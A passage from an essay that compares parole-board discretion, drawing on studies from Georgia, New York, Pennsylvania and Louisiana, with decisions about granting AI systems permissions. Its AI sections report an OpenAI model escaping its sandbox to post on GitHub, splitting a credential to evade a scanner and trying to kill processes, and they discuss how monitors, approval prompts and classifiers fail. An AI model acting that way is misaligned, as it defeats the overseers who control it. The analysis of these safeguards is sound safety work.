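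Kuziemko compared this group with people whose offences the policy didn't cover, before and after it began. The affected group's rate of return to prison rose by about 6.5 percentage points relative to the others, in a sample where 22% returned. The share with at least one disciplinary offence rose by 2.4 points. The affected group also completed fewer prison programmes, although she is cautious about this result because prisons were getting better at recording completions.

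The number of disciplinary offences rose by about 13% when Kuziemko left out the worst-behaved 2% of prisoners, but the increase wasn't statistically significant when she included everyone. She suggests, plausibly, that the worst-behaved prisoners never had a realistic hope of parole.

An increase of 6.5 points across the whole group is large for a policy that changed few people's release dates by much. It makes sense only if many prisoners who would never have got early parole had been behaving better because they hoped for it. The policy may also have shortened the time some people spent under supervision after release, and losing that help could have increased reoffending even if nobody's motivation changed. But prisoners also behaved worse inside prison, which suggests that motivation was at least part of the cause.

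Kuziemko estimates that extending the policy to all offences would have raised Georgia's prison population by about 10% and increased crime, assuming other prisoners would have reacted the same way. She also found no sign that judges compensated by fitting sentences more closely to individuals, which weakens the case of reformers who expect courts to take over the board's work.

These results are evidence against one kind of rule, a sentence that a prisoner can do nothing to shorten. Kuziemko says they don't settle the wider argument between discretion and rules. Georgia gave no automatic credit for good behaviour, whereas Minnesota's prisoners can earn a third off their sentences without a parole board. A rule like Minnesota's keeps an incentive to behave, although it can't respond to changes that the people who wrote it didn't think of.

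### Why studies disagree about time in prison

The Georgia results are hard to reconcile with the Israeli and Quebec findings that favour early release. This disagreement matters for Kuziemko's argument because, if prison made people more dangerous, holding risky prisoners longer would never reduce their risk to an acceptable level.

Some of the conflict may come from whether researchers count returns to prison for broken parole conditions, as it did in Quebec. But Kuziemko reports that her results also hold for new convictions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

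People who serve longer are older and further from the crime when they leave, and whatever crisis led to the offence may have passed. In Georgia, each additional year of age lowered the chance of return by only about 0.7 percentage points, so a month of ageing accounts for very little of the 1.3-point effect. Recovery from a crisis could account for more, but Kuziemko cannot separate it from the effect of prison itself.

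Conditions after release also differ. Most of Quebec's parolees went to a halfway house. Kuziemko cites research on a 2006 Italian pardon that released people early but exposed them to a longer sentence if they reoffended, and they reoffended less. People released early under a 1996 French pardon reoffended more. Because "early release" covers quite different treatments, given to different people leaving prisons of very different quality, there is probably no single figure for the effect of a month in prison.

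### New York's board against a statistical ranking

A board can respond to risk and still miss most of what its own records reveal about it. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, measured how much the New York board was missing. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 4,168 men whom the board had paroled between 2012 and 2015, and trained a statistical model to predict which of them the police would arrest within three years. The model used 91 recorded facts, such as age, past arrests, the current offence and time in prison.
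2. They used the model to predict the risk of everyone who had a hearing, including those the board refused.
3. They ranked all of these people from the safest to the riskiest.
4. They calculated what would have happened if the board had released people in that order.

The model combines several prediction methods, giving more weight to those that did better on people left out of their training data. When comparing a parolee who was later arrested with one who wasn't, the model gave the higher risk to the one who was arrested 79% of the time. For violent felony arrests, the figure was 72%.

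The people the board released and the people it refused turned out to have very similar predicted risks. Laqueur and Copus estimate the following for 2015, depending on how far the model understates the danger of those refused:

| | Highest release rate without raising the arrest rate | Any arrest within three years, if the board still released 20% | Violent felony arrest, if the board still released 20% |
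|---|---|---|---|
| What the board did | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| Ranking, if the predictions are right | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Ranking, if refused prisoners are twice as risky as predicted | 49% | 17% | 3% |

So even on a pessimistic assumption, the board could have more than doubled its releases without raising the arrest rate, which is the share of released people whom the police arrest. The number of arrests would still have risen. Of 1,000 applicants, the board released about 200, and the police arrested about 66 of them. If it had released 490 with the same arrest rate, the police would have arrested about 162. Some of the extra 96 would have offended anyway after a later release, but others would still have been in prison.

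The right-hand columns avoid this problem because the number of releases stays the same. Under the pessimistic assumption, releasing a different 200 people would have cut the number later arrested from about 66 to 34.

### People the board never released

One objection is that nobody knows what the refused prisoners would have done if released. The board may have seen something in the interview that made a man with a good record look dangerous. A model trained only on people who passed the interview would underestimate the risk of those who failed it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Laqueur and Copus checked for it in three ways.

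The analysis began with 3,642 men who got a second hearing after being refused parole. If the first board had seen something damning that wasn't in the data, these men should have been granted parole less often at the second hearing than expected from their records. The expected rate was about 20%, and the actual rate was 24%.

A more direct check used 6,784 men whom the board had refused to parole and who left prison later, when their sentences ended. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately but underestimated their arrests for violent felonies, predicting 9% when the actual figure was 11.7%. These men typically left about nine months after their last hearing, which is little time for a dangerous person to change.

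The board's release rate rose to 31% in 2017, apparently because of press criticism and new commissioners. Many of the people it released that year would probably have stayed in prison under the old standard. The model predicted that 15% of everyone released in 2017 would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the additional parolees account for the whole difference, their arrest rate was about 50% higher than predicted. The rate of arrests for violent crimes matched the prediction.

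Doubling the predicted risk of everyone refused parole therefore looks cautious. The case for this is weakest for people serving life. Their sentences never run out, so the check on 6,784 men provides no evidence about them, and a board has the most reason to be careful with people who have killed.

Another objection is that New York's law doesn't tell the board to rank people by risk, and it forbids a release that would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". Laqueur and Copus accept this, and describe their results as an assessment of the law as well as the board. But retribution doesn't fully explain the board's decisions. About 1% of parolees who had served time for second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those who had served time for third-degree burglary. The board had been slightly more willing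 than average to release both groups, when it should have been much harder on the murderers if it was putting retribution ahead of safety, or on the burglars if it cared about safety.

Laqueur and Copus also find that the board could have released equal shares of each racial group while releasing almost as many people in total. Their results are similar when they remove race from the model. They examine violent felonies separately, partly because biased policing should matter less for those crimes.

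The findings from New York and Georgia conflict less than they seem to. Kuziemko compared Georgia's board with fixed release dates, while Laqueur and Copus compared New York's with a good statistical ranking. A mediocre board could do better than fixed dates and still do much worse than the ranking. The boards also had different jobs, since Georgia's set a release date for each prisoner while New York's mostly decided whether to grant release.

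### What each remedy would change

Anyone who wants to improve a parole board has to decide which kind of error to reduce. Some remedies reduce noise but not bias, and some discard useful information about the prisoner.

| Remedy | Bias | Noise | Relevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, with reasons for departures | Keeps any bias built into the guidelines, but makes it easier to find | Falls if members mostly follow them | Leaves room for unusual facts |
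| Presumptive release | Counters a general lean towards refusal | Falls in routine cases | Makes the board produce evidence of danger |
| Several independent votes | Stays, if members share it | Falls, except in evenly divided cases | Can increase, since members notice different things |
| Published grant rates | May expose it, or add political pressure to refuse | May reduce differences in severity | No direct effect |
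| Scheduled breaks | Little effect | Falls only as far as tired members decide differently | May improve attention |
| Risk scores | Carries over bias in the records | Falls if members follow the score | Loses whatever the score omits |

Requiring a board to explain its decisions works only if someone can act on bad explanations. Alabama's board departed from its guidelines in most cases with few consequences. Since 2016, New York has required a written explanation when a refusal departs from the applicant's risk score. Its release rate rose from 20% in 2015 to 43% in 2018, but the governor also appointed six commissioners in 2017, so the rule may not have caused the increase. Laqueur and Copus cite a later review of 168 refusals, in which most of the applicants still had low risk scores.

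Presumptive release goes further because it changes the result when the board is unsure. A bill in New York would require release unless the record shows a current and unreasonable risk that supervision can't reduce. It would also delete the passage about the seriousness of the crime. Laqueur and Copus's model gives a rough estimate of the possible increase in arrests. If the board had released everyone at the hearing, they predict that 35% would have been arrested within three years, compared with 31% of those it actually released. For violent felonies, the figures are 8% and 6.9%.

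They suggest that parole release may not be worth keeping if prisoners could leave at the end of the minimum term. That would be a much gentler form of abolition than Georgia's 90% rule. But their calculation assumes that prisoners would behave as they do now, and Kuziemko's results give reason to doubt that. A presumption of release at the minimum term that could be overturned for serious misconduct would preserve some of the incentive to behave well.

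The value of extra votes depends on how divided the members are. Suppose that 80% of a large board would release a certain prisoner. If one randomly chosen member decides, he has an 80% chance of parole. If three members vote independently and the majority decides, his chance is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

Majority voting makes the view most board members hold more likely to prevail, even when that view is wrong. If 80% of members would release a prisoner, two separate three-member panels would disagree about his case about 19% of the time, compared with 32% for two members deciding alone. If members are evenly split, he has a 50% chance of release under either system. If only 30% would release someone who ought to go free, a three-member vote lowers his chance from 30% to 22%.

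The votes also have to be independent. Georgia's members can see how their colleagues voted, and Pennsylvania's interviewers question the prisoner together, so neither board gets the full benefit.

Scheduled breaks are inexpensive and humane, but they may not change many decisions, since leniency did not recover after lunch in the American arraignment court with fixed mealtimes. Hearing cases in random order would do more, because the same kinds of prisoners would no longer always go last, although a tired board member could still be harsh.

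### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's board

Pennsylvania has tried giving its parole board statistical forecasts while leaving the decision to the members. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates a system that grew out of the state's response to the killings by parolees in 2008. The system predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime or not arrested at all. The board also receives a measure of each forecast's reliability, based on how consistently the method makes the same prediction for that person.

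When the state introduced the system in late 2012, some forecasts weren't ready in time for the hearing. The delays seemed to have little to do with the prisoners, so comparing hearings with and without forecasts was close to an experiment. Among people at their first hearing, the board paroled 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one.

Officials had given priority to people serving time for violent crimes, so these people were overrepresented among those with forecasts. This could explain around half of the four-point difference, so Berk reports results for them and other prisoners separately. The table shows the share paroled when the forecast was highly reliable. For people in the "without" columns, the forecast came too late for the board to see.

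| Forecast | Non-violent offence, without | Non-violent offence, with | Violent offence, without | Violent offence, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Other arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |

The clearest change was a 15-point fall in the release rate for people whose current offence wasn't violent but whom the system expected to commit violence. The board had presumably considered them fairly safe. Berk notes that the current offence adds little to a prediction once other facts are available, although the board hadn't fully accepted this. For people already serving time for violence, a reliable forecast made almost no difference, but a moderately reliable forecast of violence went with a fall from 61% to 43%. This is odd if members were giving more weight to more reliable forecasts.

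Members didn't always follow the system's forecasts, and still released 39% of the non-violent offenders who were reliably forecast to become violent. They also used the system more to refuse people than to release them. Favourable forecasts raised the grant rate by only two or three percentage points, so a board that leans towards refusal may act more on a neutral tool's unfavourable forecasts than on its favourable ones.

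Berk concludes that, on balance, the forecasts reduced re-arrests for both violent and non-violent crimes. He reached that conclusion by a less direct method than he used to compare release decisions. He also worked on the forecasts, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing. He compares release rates, not individual board members' decisions, so it remains unknown whether the forecasts made members agree more often.

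### Louisiana's cut-off

Louisiana uses a risk score much more rigidly. It now requires prisoners to have a low score and three years with a clean disciplinary record before they can get a hearing. This removes one source of noise, because no board member's mood or philosophy affects who meets the requirement.

The drawback is that a score can't fall in response to things it doesn't measure. A prisoner can meet the disciplinary requirement by staying out of trouble for three years, but if his score depends mainly on earlier convictions and his age when he first got into trouble, nothing he does in prison will lower it much. Someone who has spent 20 years changing his life could get the same decision as someone who served 20 years without trying to change. A board with full discretion might also refuse to release him, but it would at least have to consider him individually first.

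The rule may also recreate the problem that Kuziemko found. People whose scores are permanently too high have no hope of parole, so they have less reason to behave or take courses, much like Georgia's prisoners under the 90% policy. A strict cut-off is also partly arbitrary, since one point can separate two nearly identical people. In Georgia one point made a difference of about three months, whereas in Louisiana it can determine whether a prisoner gets a hearing.

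The rule also does little to reduce noise in decisions about the people who pass. A low enough score is required for release but doesn't guarantee it, and Louisiana's board still refuses most of the people it hears. Hawaii paroles almost everyone with a low score, using the same kind of tool to limit the board's discretion to refuse parole rather than prisoners' eligibility for it.

The accuracy of the New York model doesn't justify Louisiana's rule. The model outperformed the board by a wide margin without any information about discipline or programmes, which suggests that a person's history predicts risk well on average. But Laqueur and Copus built it to evaluate the board, and explicitly don't recommend using it to decide cases.

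### Hungry judges as an argument for algorithms

People who favour such tools often cite the hungry-judges study, which makes human judges look so arbitrary that almost any software seems better. Chatziathanasiou found it cited in academic work, policy papers and opinion articles about artificial intelligence in law, usually to answer the worry that algorithms are biased. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, replied that humans are biased too, and used judges' harsher decisions before lunch as an illustration.

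Chatziathanasiou objects that this argument misdescribes the problem. Decision tools can disadvantage some groups through facts that correlate with race, companies may keep the tools' workings secret, and judges may trust the tools too much. He cites an experiment in which warning people about a tool's limits did little to prevent them from trusting it too much. Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how bad human decisions are, so exaggerating human failings distorts the comparison. He writes that if Israel had handed parole to an algorithm because of the study, it would have accepted new risks without fixing a real problem.

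He also worries about trust in the courts, which need public support to stay independent. Far-right politicians in Germany have already used the study to demand harsher sentences and a "diet" for judges, meaning less money. This is a good reason to describe the evidence accurately, but not to play down established faults.

Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias may still be a valid argument for decision aids. Supporters of these tools can make that argument without claiming that hungry judges are harsher, because there is other evidence. Prisoners' chances depend on which board member they get, even when assignment is close to random. New York's board released people in an order only weakly related to risk, and Pennsylvania's board made somewhat different choices when it had forecasts.

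The better evidence also supports a different kind of tool. If hunger were the main problem, moving lunch earlier would cost less than buying software. If members disagree about how much risk to accept, a forecast alone won't resolve the disagreement, because two members can believe the same forecast and still vote differently. Forecasts are most useful where members misjudge the risk, as Pennsylvania's board may have done with people whose current offence wasn't violent.

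## Relying on human discretion to expand AI permissions

AI companies also have to decide how much risk to accept each time they consider giving a system a new permission, such as internet access. Company committees decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Users then decide what the model may do on their own computers, sometimes approving one action at a time.

### Who decides now

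OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. The company won't release a model with High capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards even during development. The word "sufficiently" leaves about as much room for judgment as a parole statute that makes release depend on whether the applicant will probably obey the law. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence. It then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks.

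Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is a step towards independent review, although the power to request a review is much weaker than the power to reverse a decision.

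Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carries out tasks in many steps and used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. On 14 August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several paid plans. In this mode, a separate AI check called a classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. According to a 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company planned to extend the arrangement to most Claude apps the following week. Human approval of single actions is therefore becoming the exception in these products.

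In the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic also says it will "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". It expects to extend autonomy according to the type of situation and the level of risk. But it acknowledges that people still have to develop the tools for telling how far they can trust an AI system's judgment. Until those tools exist, someone has to decide without them how much trust is enough.

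### A pause and a restoration

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company withdrew and then restored access to a model it was testing in limited internal use. The model could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but the test's own instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub.

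In another test, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole credential.

OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

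OpenAI had unusually good evidence because it could replay the model's misconduct with new safeguards in place, which a parole board cannot do with a prisoner. But it had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replays mostly show that it fixed problems it already knew about. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misconduct in a replay, so a replay can go well by chance.

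The severity ratings also involved judgment. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command to stop every process it could in its computing environment, and the command failed only because it timed out. A reviewer who rated attempts instead of results might have rated the case more severe. OpenAI doesn't say who decided to restore access, or what result would have led them to refuse.

### How approvals change with experience

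*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Code use republished by The Greek Courier, reports that people with older accounts more often let the agent run without any manual approval. They also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that top users let it work for more than 40 minutes at a stretch. Experienced users seem to move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

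Anthropic describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but it also notes that users had to approve every action unless they changed the settings. Some may have wanted the agent to have more independence from the start and taken a while to change them. People who distrust the agent may stop using it, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody changed their mind. A study that followed the same people over time could separate these explanations.

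Users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August figure was 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Better evidence of carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to read plans. People can reject a plan merely because they'd prefer another approach, so the comparison isn't exact.

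Approvals also depend on the circumstances. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent's work varied with their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue. An agent that learned its permissions from past approvals could gain permissions because someone was too tired to review its requests carefully.

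### What would correspond to the parole findings

For each extraneous factor in parole decisions, the table shows what could play the same role in decisions about AI permissions. An effect is "measured" if published data exist on it in AI permissions, "plausible" if related evidence or a known incentive suggests it, and "unsupported" if there is neither.

| Factor in parole | Counterpart in AI permissions | Users approving actions | Company committees |
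|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Reviewer | Measured, from self-reports | Plausible |
| Race | Model's maker | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Race | Model's manner | Plausible | Plausible |
| Politics and notorious crimes | Launch dates, rivals and recent incidents | Measured for awareness of incidents, otherwise plausible | Plausible |
| Hearing order | Long runs of approvals | Measured once, by the vendor | Unsupported |

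How much autonomy an AI agent gets depends a good deal on which user is deciding. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The remaining 70% could reflect how individual developers treat particular kinds of work, other influences, or error in the answers.

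These figures don't measure arbitrariness as the Pennsylvania study does, because nobody assigned requests to developers at random. About 38% of the developers worked on live systems that other people depend on, and a developer with a hobby project can reasonably give an agent more freedom. The developers also rated themselves. There seem to be no comparable data for company committees, but judges have disagreed widely when given the same file, and committee members may too.

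A company's safety record can be a good reason to trust or distrust its models, so a model's maker isn't a perfect counterpart to race. The maker becomes an extraneous factor when a reviewer trusts a familiar brand more than its record justifies. It is unknown whether human reviewers do this when granting permissions, but there is some evidence about AI reviewers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites research in which language models favoured their own answers or those of closely related models.

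A more serious concern is that parole boards can mistake an articulate prisoner for a reformed one, and an agent can likewise produce a fluent explanation of why any action is safe. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's own messages from its classifier, along with the results of the agent's searches and commands. When the classifier could see this material, it did worse on a test set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The test was small, and because it restored both kinds of material at once, it can't show how much of the decline came from the agent's explanations. Still, these explanations could easily sway human reviewers too.

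Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. A rival's release is not evidence of whether OpenAI's own model is safe, although it may reduce how much harm OpenAI would prevent by withholding that model. Because the policy is in writing, outsiders can at least criticise it, as they can Louisiana's eligibility rules. An unwritten habit of approving more requests as a launch date approaches would be harder to defend. There are no published data on such a habit, but the effect of time pressure on users makes it plausible.

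Parole boards tend to become stricter after a notorious crime, but Wu and colleagues found the opposite association among the developers. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless, so people who rely heavily on agents probably hear about more incidents and also check less. OpenAI's pause also differed from Pennsylvania's moratorium, because the company was reacting to the model's own conduct.

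### Fifty prompts later

The closest counterpart to the hungry-judges study is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

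The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like fatigue or habit, but it may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Testers who click through quickly see more prompts, and they may have been less careful from the beginning. The comparison is sound if the researchers placed the dangerous prompt at random and nearly all testers reached the fiftieth prompt, but Anthropic doesn't report whether either was the case. Fatigue alone is also an unlikely explanation, because even fresh testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands.

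The testers had no code of their own to lose, so their results probably understate how careful people are with valuable work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. But real mishaps also suggest that approval prompts often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions go through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do, so a rest break wouldn't help the reviewer foresee the consequences.

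General conscientiousness also doesn't seem to carry over to approvals. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were more careful with several sensitive kinds of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

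Company committees may hear only a few requests a year, so there is no reason to expect a fiftieth-prompt effect there.

### Where the comparison with parole breaks down

A committee's decisions are hard to study when it makes only a few. If two committees each decided ten cases and both tended to grant about half, chance alone would typically separate their grant rates by about 22 percentage points. The methods used to identify strict and lenient members in Quebec and Pennsylvania need hundreds or thousands of decisions. They could work for users' approvals, but there are too few decisions to release a model.

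A decision to give a model more permissions also applies to every copy of it. Suppose a parole board has an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing each of 1,000 prisoners. It will make about 100 mistakes, and rarely more than 120. If a committee has the same 10% chance of wrongly granting a permission to a model with 1,000 copies, there is a 90% chance of no mistake and a 10% chance that all 1,000 copies wrongly receive it. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a single misjudgment can now affect every copy at once. Anthropic similarly notes that errors in Claude's own decisions can repeat across many conversations.

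A company can withdraw a permission from every copy of an AI system as quickly as it granted it, which no parole board can do with released prisoners. But the company can't always undo the effects of what the system has already done. OpenAI soon closed the model's unauthorised contribution on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries.

An AI model's past behaviour is also harder to interpret than a prisoner's. OpenAI had retrained its model before restoring access, so some of the model's earlier record, good and bad, may no longer apply, whereas a prisoner who has behaved well for five years is the same person at the hearing. A model that nobody has altered also doesn't mature by spending another month in a sandbox, so the extra time helps only if people use it to test the model or improve the safeguards.

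Parole board members' incentives lean towards refusal, whereas AI companies can earn more by granting permissions that make their products more useful. Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Users also want their work done. Bias in AI permissions therefore probably leans towards granting them. A presumption of release is a sensible correction for some parole boards, but a similar presumption for AI permissions could make this bias worse.

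The most useful difference between parole decisions and AI permission requests is that people can easily judge an AI request again. The file is digital, the model can repeat the task in a sandbox, and a second reviewer needn't know what the first one decided. Parole is so hard to study because its decisions lack this second judgment.

### An audit with two reviewers

Suppose that a company gives two reviewers the same 40 permission requests, and they work without consulting each other. The results are:

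| | B grants | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A grants | 12 | 6 |
| A refuses | 6 | 16 |

The two reviewers agree on 28 of the 40 requests, or 70%. Each grants 18, or 45%, but the decision on 12 requests depends on which reviewer reads them.

Two reviewers with these grant rates would sometimes agree even if they decided at random. They would both grant 45% × 45% of requests and both refuse 55% × 55%:

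chance agreement = 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually used:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers agree more than chance would predict, but far from reliably. With only 40 requests, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.7. The company would need more than 300 requests to measure kappa to within 0.1.

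The correction for chance matters even more when reviewers approve nearly everything. Two Claude Code users who each approved 97% of prompts at random would agree 94% of the time. Two reviewers who granted every request would agree perfectly, even if some requests were dangerous. An audit should therefore include some requests for which the company already knows the right answer, as Anthropic's experiment did.

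The company could also use the audit to test whether extraneous factors affect decisions. It could tell half the reviewers that the launch is next week and the other half that it is months away, and keep the rest of the file the same. It could remove the agent's explanation from some copies, or change the maker's name. Returning a file to the same reviewer a month later would show how much one person's decisions vary, as long as the reviewer didn't recognise it.

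Blinding can also remove relevant information. Anthropic's classifier isn't shown the results of the agent's searches, so it can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it is trying to cancel. A company could limit this loss by giving reviewers a model's safety record without its name, though an experienced reviewer might guess which model it was.

### AI systems as reviewers

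A company that wants a cheap second opinion might ask another AI model, but the order in which a model sees things can sway its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three models compare 1,120 pairs of answers, then swapped the order within each pair. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a small Qwen model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. Some of this inconsistency may come from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the order.

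*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the order in which two answers are presented affects how they are judged most when they are close in quality. If permission decisions work the same way, borderline requests are the most likely to be decided arbitrarily.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer for 21 of 29 questions, which would rarely happen by chance. GPT-4.1-mini did so for 17, which is compatible with no preference. The paper presents this as an important difference between the models, but with 29 questions the gap between 21 and 17 could be due to chance.

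Some published estimates are also too high because of how researchers obtain the verdict. A common shortcut is to read it from the probabilities the model gives to its first token (roughly, its first word), without letting it write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this exaggerated the effect of position in every condition they tested. Some models don't begin their response with a verdict, and reading one from the first token anyway tends to give whichever answer was presented first.

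The effect can also be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) collected 15,000 AI rankings of answers from five models. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. Most of these studies used small or older models, so they are a poor guide to the effect's size in the best current ones.

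Permission reviewers usually judge one action against written criteria instead of comparing two answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* is more relevant here because it tested AI judges that score answers against a rubric. It found that the order of the possible scores and the order of the criteria both affected the result. Permission decisions could therefore depend more on the order of a safety policy's paragraphs, and less on its wording, than expected.

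Order effects are much easier to correct in a model than in a judge. A company can ask a model the same question in several orders and send the case to a person if the answers differ. The same check wouldn't work on a parole board member, who would remember the prisoner.

Anthropic's classifier didn't become less strict as sessions grew longer, so it avoids at least one kind of noise. But in the earlier tests it missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach, or about nine. It usually detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. Replacing a thousand users' separate judgments with one classifier's reduces noise, but the users then all share its weaknesses, and its mistakes can become a bias across all their decisions.

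### Rules, judgment and structure

Advocates of fixed rules can point to testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Some fixed rules suit permissions well. In auto mode, for example, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A person who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Rules that users write work less well. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants had written in advance blocked less overreach than either human approval of each action or automated review. A model can also learn to get around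 a rule, as OpenAI's did when it split the credential. Each step might have passed a check applied to one action at a time.

The same OpenAI case also supports relying on human judgment. The company's existing tests had missed the misconduct, and people found it because they were watching the model at work. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests that they can exercise judgment when they have something meaningful to judge. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted similar conditions before giving agents more freedom. They asked for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects in more than half of their responses on this point.

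Structured discretion seems the best fit for both levels, though for different reasons. Users make so many small decisions that they can't give each one much attention, and auto mode leaves them mainly the unusual ones. Besides the experiment, Anthropic reviewed real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Because the review covered only flagged sessions, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, these figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

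Company committees, by contrast, make few decisions, each with high stakes, so they can take several independent votes and record their reasons. OpenAI has written thresholds and an advisory group, but its leadership can presumably depart from the group's advice, as parole boards depart from their guidelines. The company could publish how often that happens and why, which would make its use of discretion easier to judge. For the restored model, it could have stated in advance what results it required from the replays.

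### If an AI system has interests

An arbitrary refusal harms people who would have benefited from the system's work. It could also wrong the system, but only if the system has interests that matter morally. Anthropic is deeply uncertain whether Claude has moral status, but takes the possibility seriously enough to study Claude's welfare. It also concedes that it may be restricting Claude in ways it would regret if it could verify that Claude was trustworthy.

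A prisoner denied parole because of which board member decided the case loses months of freedom. It is less clear what an AI system loses when someone denies it internet access, since it may have no interest in being online even if it has other interests. The more plausible wrong would be to treat a trustworthy system as untrustworthy for reasons unrelated to its conduct, particularly after promising it more autonomy as trust grows. If Anthropic's promise to do this for Claude is a real obligation, refusing Claude a permission because a reviewer was tired would break it.

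Granting an AI system permissions arbitrarily can hurt people who had no part in the decision, and every copy of the system can do that harm at once. Anthropic argues that a well-meaning model loses very little by accepting human control, while control over a badly motivated one could prevent a disaster. This is persuasive as long as the model loses little from the restrictions. If it has strong interests in acting freely, the loss from refusing it permissions also multiplies with the number of copies, and the argument needs to include that loss.

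A simple calculation shows how much this might change. Let G be the gain from giving a permission to a trustworthy system, H the harm from giving it to an untrustworthy one, and p the probability that the system is untrustworthy. Granting is better if:

p < G / (G + H)

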